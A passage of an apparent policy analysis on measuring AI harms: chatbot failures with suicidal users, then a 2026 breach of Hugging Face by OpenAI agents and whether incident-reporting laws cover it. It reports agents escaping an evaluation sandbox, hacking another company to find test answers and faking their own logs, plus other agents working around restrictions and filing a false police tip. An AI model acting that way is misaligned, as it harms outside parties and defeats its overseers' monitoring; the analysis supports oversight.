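The rate falls and the total rises in every row, so the direction of both changes looks fairly reliable. The size of the fall looks less reliable, because all three rows still rely on tests that OpenAI designed, and the clinicians it recruited agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

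The 0.15 percent figure also has problems. OpenAI measured it around October 2025, but the researchers applied it to every month from January 2024. It covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the researchers were asking about anyone who seeks support over suicidal thoughts. Such rare conversations are also hard to detect accurately. Suppose 0.10 percent of users have them, and a detector catches nine in ten of those users but wrongly flags 0.06 percent of everyone else. It would flag 0.15 percent of users, and two-fifths of those would be false alarms. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates for the detector.

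### An inadequate response is not an injury

Unlike an injury log, which records people who were hurt, this estimate is based on responses that fell short of a company's standard, and most of the people who received one may have come to no harm. It is closer to a refinery's count of overfilled towers than to its count of casualties. The number is still useful because failures of this kind can contribute to a death, but nobody should describe it as 4 million people harmed.

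The estimated rate also does not show how chatbots affect the number of suicides. Many of these users were at risk before they used a chatbot, so finding the share of deaths due to chatbots would require a comparison group, as with occupational cancers. Some users may have sought help because a chatbot urged them to. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI prevents, but do not attempt one.

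### Newer figures

Another year of announcements has not provided a better rate. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new figure for conversations about suicide. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative gain, the share of safe responses could have risen from 40 to 60 percent, cutting failures by a third, or from 60 to 90 percent, cutting them by three-quarters. Researchers still have to use the old prevalence figure, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) did in November.

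OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, used a different measure of exposure, which was time. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story that relays Reuters. Minutes of use could serve as a denominator, but only with a count of failures from the same accounts.

Independent testers can check how often a chatbot fails to respond properly to suicidal users, but not how often such users turn to it. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, ran the same prompts on teenage accounts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that the new version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account set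 off no alerts, even when the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests might have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could help settle the dispute with its own data. In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had listed data the company had not disclosed, including how often the system fails to send an alert and how many families have linked accounts. The institute is not entirely disinterested either, because some of its funding comes from companies whose products it rates.

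Surveys can measure exposure without a company's help. About one in eight American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for mental health advice, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). That is about 80 times OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but the figures are compatible because asking for advice about anxiety is far more common than planning suicide, and the survey did not ask about a single week's conversations. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that differing definitions may explain why published estimates vary so much. According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, the paper proposes standardised reporting, with separate categories for crises, people seeking clinical help and broader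 emotional use. If every large company counted crisis conversations in the same way, analysts would no longer need to use ChatGPT as a proxy for its competitors, but they would still need someone outside the companies to grade the chatbots' responses.

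## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: what the reporting laws caught

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff had detected and stopped the intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). California and the EU already required AI developers to report serious incidents, so the breach is a good test of what those laws catch.

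OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks. OpenAI meant the test to stay inside an isolated environment, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, though nobody had told them to attack another company. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

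According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI has said that it learned of the breach only after Hugging Face announced it. The victim therefore knew about the harm before the developer did, which is a difficulty for laws that rely on the developer to report it.

The size of the event depends on what is counted. The research non-profit METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, according to a September summary in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions. An incident database would probably count one incident.

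METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI let them in. The company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore much more informative about what the agents did than about what the company knew.

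### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report.

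| What SB 53 covers | The breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or their theft or alteration, if it causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
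| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The public facts clearly support this for the injury and damage tests. It is less clear for the deception test, because METR's report, published about two weeks after the hearing, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

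The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to its deception test, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover faked logs. The lawyer would still have to show that the logs demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't explain how to measure that. The office did not change its position after METR's report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

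If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. The public would not have seen the report, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records rules. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of the reports it has reviewed.

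Large developers also have to send the office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The default schedule is every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials could learn from these summaries that a company was worried about its agents, but the summaries cover risk assessments and can't replace reports of actual incidents.

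An annual summary that listed no incidents could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition was too narrow, or that companies were ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Requiring companies to report incidents does not guarantee a full count, just as it does not when employers must report injuries.

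The governor's office responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires a yearly review of only three definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies it covers. The required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so any change to that definition would have to come from the legislature without a review to prompt it.

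State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The earlier bill would also have required annual outside audits of the leading companies, though nobody can know whether an audit would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that both laws cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. On that reading, if the Hugging Face breach were repeated in January 2027, it would still not require a report in any of the three states, so the 72-hour deadline would not apply.

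### The EU's wider definition

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Providers must also describe possible corrective measures, which California does not require.

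The deadlines for these reports come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself sets no number of days. Under the Code, the limits for an initial report range from two to 15 days. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This schedule lets a company report an incident quickly, before it knows the cause.

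| | California | New York and Illinois | EU, most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | State authorities | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
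| Did the breach qualify? | No, according to officials | Probably not, had the laws been in force | Disputed |

If OpenAI discovered its part in the breach on 16 July, the earliest date consistent with its account, and every law covered it, the 72-hour limit would have expired on 19 July, the Code's five-day limit on 21 July, and California's limit on 31 July. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July.

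Deciding when the clock starts is harder. If someone at OpenAI should have recognised the irregular activity in May as a serious incident, the company was weeks late by any of these standards. If discovery means knowing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it was fairly quick. Counting from discovery also gives more time to a developer that is slow to investigate odd behaviour. The American order on driverless cars partly avoids this by starting the clock when a company hears of an alleged crash from any source.

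Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether the EU duty applied. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. DIGITAL SME argues in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that GPT-5.6 Sol's provider had to report serious incidents because the model was already available in Europe. Both positions are reasonable, since the test combined a released model with an unreleased one.

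The meaning of "serious" is also disputed. The Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think it arguably doesn't cover the breach. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Two such cases follow from the disputes above. If only an unreleased model had escaped from the test, the exemption would be a stronger defence. If the agents had broken into a company and taken nothing of value, the provider could argue that the harm was not serious. In both cases the developer would have lost control of its agents just as completely, and other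 developers could learn the same lesson.

OpenAI notified the AI Office. The duty to report had applied since 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce it, for example by demanding information, until 2 August 2026. The breach happened just before that date. Fischer and Presta write that the office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation was probably still informal, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month.

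The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. An amendment in force since July has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). So in December 2026 the EU's duty to report incidents applies to the developer of a leading chatbot model but not yet to a bank whose credit-scoring software wrongly rejects thousands of applicants.

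### What companies chose to publish

Most of what the public knows about AI agents' misbehaviour in 2026 comes from announcements that no law required. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, described unintended actions that its model Claude had taken on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

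A developer that reads Anthropic's report can check whether its own evaluations have live internet access. But OpenAI's 19 cases are weak evidence of how often incidents happen, because OpenAI decided what to look for and what to publish. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents at leading developers. The two counts presumably differ because they cover different companies and use different thresholds and units, and neither has a published denominator.

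Voluntary disclosure was also slow. In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. In July Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

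In the Medicare case, the dates suggest that OpenAI took roughly two months to discover the breach and another month to report it. A 72-hour deadline would have removed nearly all of the reporting delay but would not have made OpenAI discover the breach sooner. OpenAI apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The Code's schedule of a short first report and later updates addresses that mistake, but a company can report early only if its monitoring detects the problem early.

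The disclosures also showed that a company's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that others might have had them too. By the end of November, Meta and Google had also acknowledged cases, though a table of incidents by company compiled in July would have shown none for Google.

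Developers can share information with each other without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) for channels that get timely information to the people who can act on it. Its members, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute noted that details of how they use the agreement were unclear. Such an agreement might help one developer fix its test environment after another's agents escape, but outsiders can't count what members share.

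### Seven proposed changes

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. The table compares each one with what happened in the breach.

| GovAI's recommendation | The problem in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Nobody died or was injured, so most of California's tests ruled the breach out |
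| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The agents escaped during an internal evaluation |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | OpenAI set the investigators' dates and topics |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | The public waited five days to learn whose agents they were |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Agents had faked parts of their logs |
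| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | California later sued OpenAI over the breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share lessons | EU rules don't make developers routinely share lessons with each other |

The first two changes would have done the most to bring the breach within the reporting laws. The breach harmed Hugging Face, so it was more than a near miss. But California's law treats it much like a leak that doesn't ignite, which an injury log would leave out. The Texas City refinery showed how much warning a company can lose by not counting such events. Extending the laws to internal evaluations could also capture early warnings, because developers test their most capable models there first, sometimes with safeguards turned down.

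Neither change would have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. The recommendations on tracing agents and keeping data are more relevant to earlier detection. If the agents had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it found the intrusion. But an identifier is useful only if the agent can't remove it, and agents that fake their own logs might try. Similarly, an investigator can trust stored data only if the agents couldn't alter it.

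Safe harbours and independent investigations conflict, because an investigation may produce the evidence that a victim needs to sue. Wei and Heim found this difficulty in other industries, where few systems serve both learning and accountability. Legislators could combine safe harbours with investigations by specifying what the protection covers. For example, a developer that reported within three days might avoid a regulator's fine for the incident but still have to compensate Hugging Face. The EU rules resemble the American injury log's no-fault rule in that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but they don't stop anyone from suing.

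In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, the CSET researchers Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, each with its own channel. Their later brief, *AI Incidents* (2025), sets out the standard content of a mandatory report and suggests that the other two channels draw on it too. The citizen channel would have mattered most in July because Hugging Face knew about the attack first. If it had filed a report on the day it found the intrusion, a regulator could have asked the leading developers whether any of their agents were missing from a test.

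California already has a weak version of this. SB 53 lets the public report critical safety incidents to the same office that developers report to. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. A victim's report would also have to explain why the event met the law's definition. Hugging Face could hardly have done that on 16 July, before anyone had publicly said which model was responsible.

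A reporting scheme that began with security incidents, as McGregor advises, would have covered the breaches at Hugging Face, Medicare and the three companies that Gemini hacked. It would probably have missed the false murder tip, because Claude could submit it without breaking into anything. That gap seems acceptable for a first scheme, though the tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

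No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. H.R. 9333, a bill proposed before the breach, would begin with voluntary steps. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising four layers of controls and audits. Audits could find incidents that a company had missed or left out, as the matching studies did for workplace injuries. They would usefully complement reporting if the auditors can see the original records and publish their findings.

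In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A large developer may sincerely want clearer rules, but it may also be able to afford compliance more easily than its smaller competitors, so its support is not strong evidence that a wider law would be cheap to comply with.

### The case for a narrow law

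Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation and bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements, which can go out of date in months. It is a weaker argument for narrow reporting, because reports are one of the main ways a government finds out which risks are real.

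*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the purpose of SB 53. A government that acts early may choose the wrong policy, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. The law is supposed to help by collecting more evidence, and the paper says California will need to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. A definition that excludes every breakout so far produces very little of that evidence.

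Companies could probably manage the reporting work. Suppose developers had to file 30,000 reports a year, and each took two hours, which is the federal regulator's estimate for a driverless-car crash report. That would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 full-time employees across the whole industry. Reports on complicated agent failures would take longer, and the burden would be heavier for a start-up than for OpenAI, but 30 employees is not a large number for companies that can afford to train these models.

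A better objection is that minor reports would bury the serious ones. Spending half an hour on each of the 30,000 reports would occupy seven or eight officials full time. If one report in 1,000 described a serious loss of control, they would have to recognise 30 important cases among thousands of minor ones, some of them in technical language that only the developer fully understands. A small office could easily overlook a warning it had on file, and the developer could then truthfully say that it had told the government.

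A third option is for legislators to require a full report whenever an agent gets into another organisation's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt, and to ask for monthly totals of lesser events. Based on the public record, that rule would have covered the Hugging Face, Medicare and Gemini cases, and an outsider could check whether an event met it. The rule would need careful wording, because companies also hire researchers to break into systems with the owners' consent.

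A wider duty could also make companies report defensively. A developer that fears a penalty for leaving something out might submit every odd log entry, adding to the noise. Or its lawyers might describe each event so cautiously that nobody can learn from the report, which SB 53's requirement for a "short and plain statement" would allow. McGregor's argument about liability applies here too, since a detailed report can help a plaintiff.

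The breach may provide some evidence about whether lawsuits discourage disclosure. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI had published a technical report on the breach and let outsiders investigate it, and other developers will notice that a lawsuit followed. But Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole event quiet, and a state has good reason to sue a company whose systems damage someone else's.
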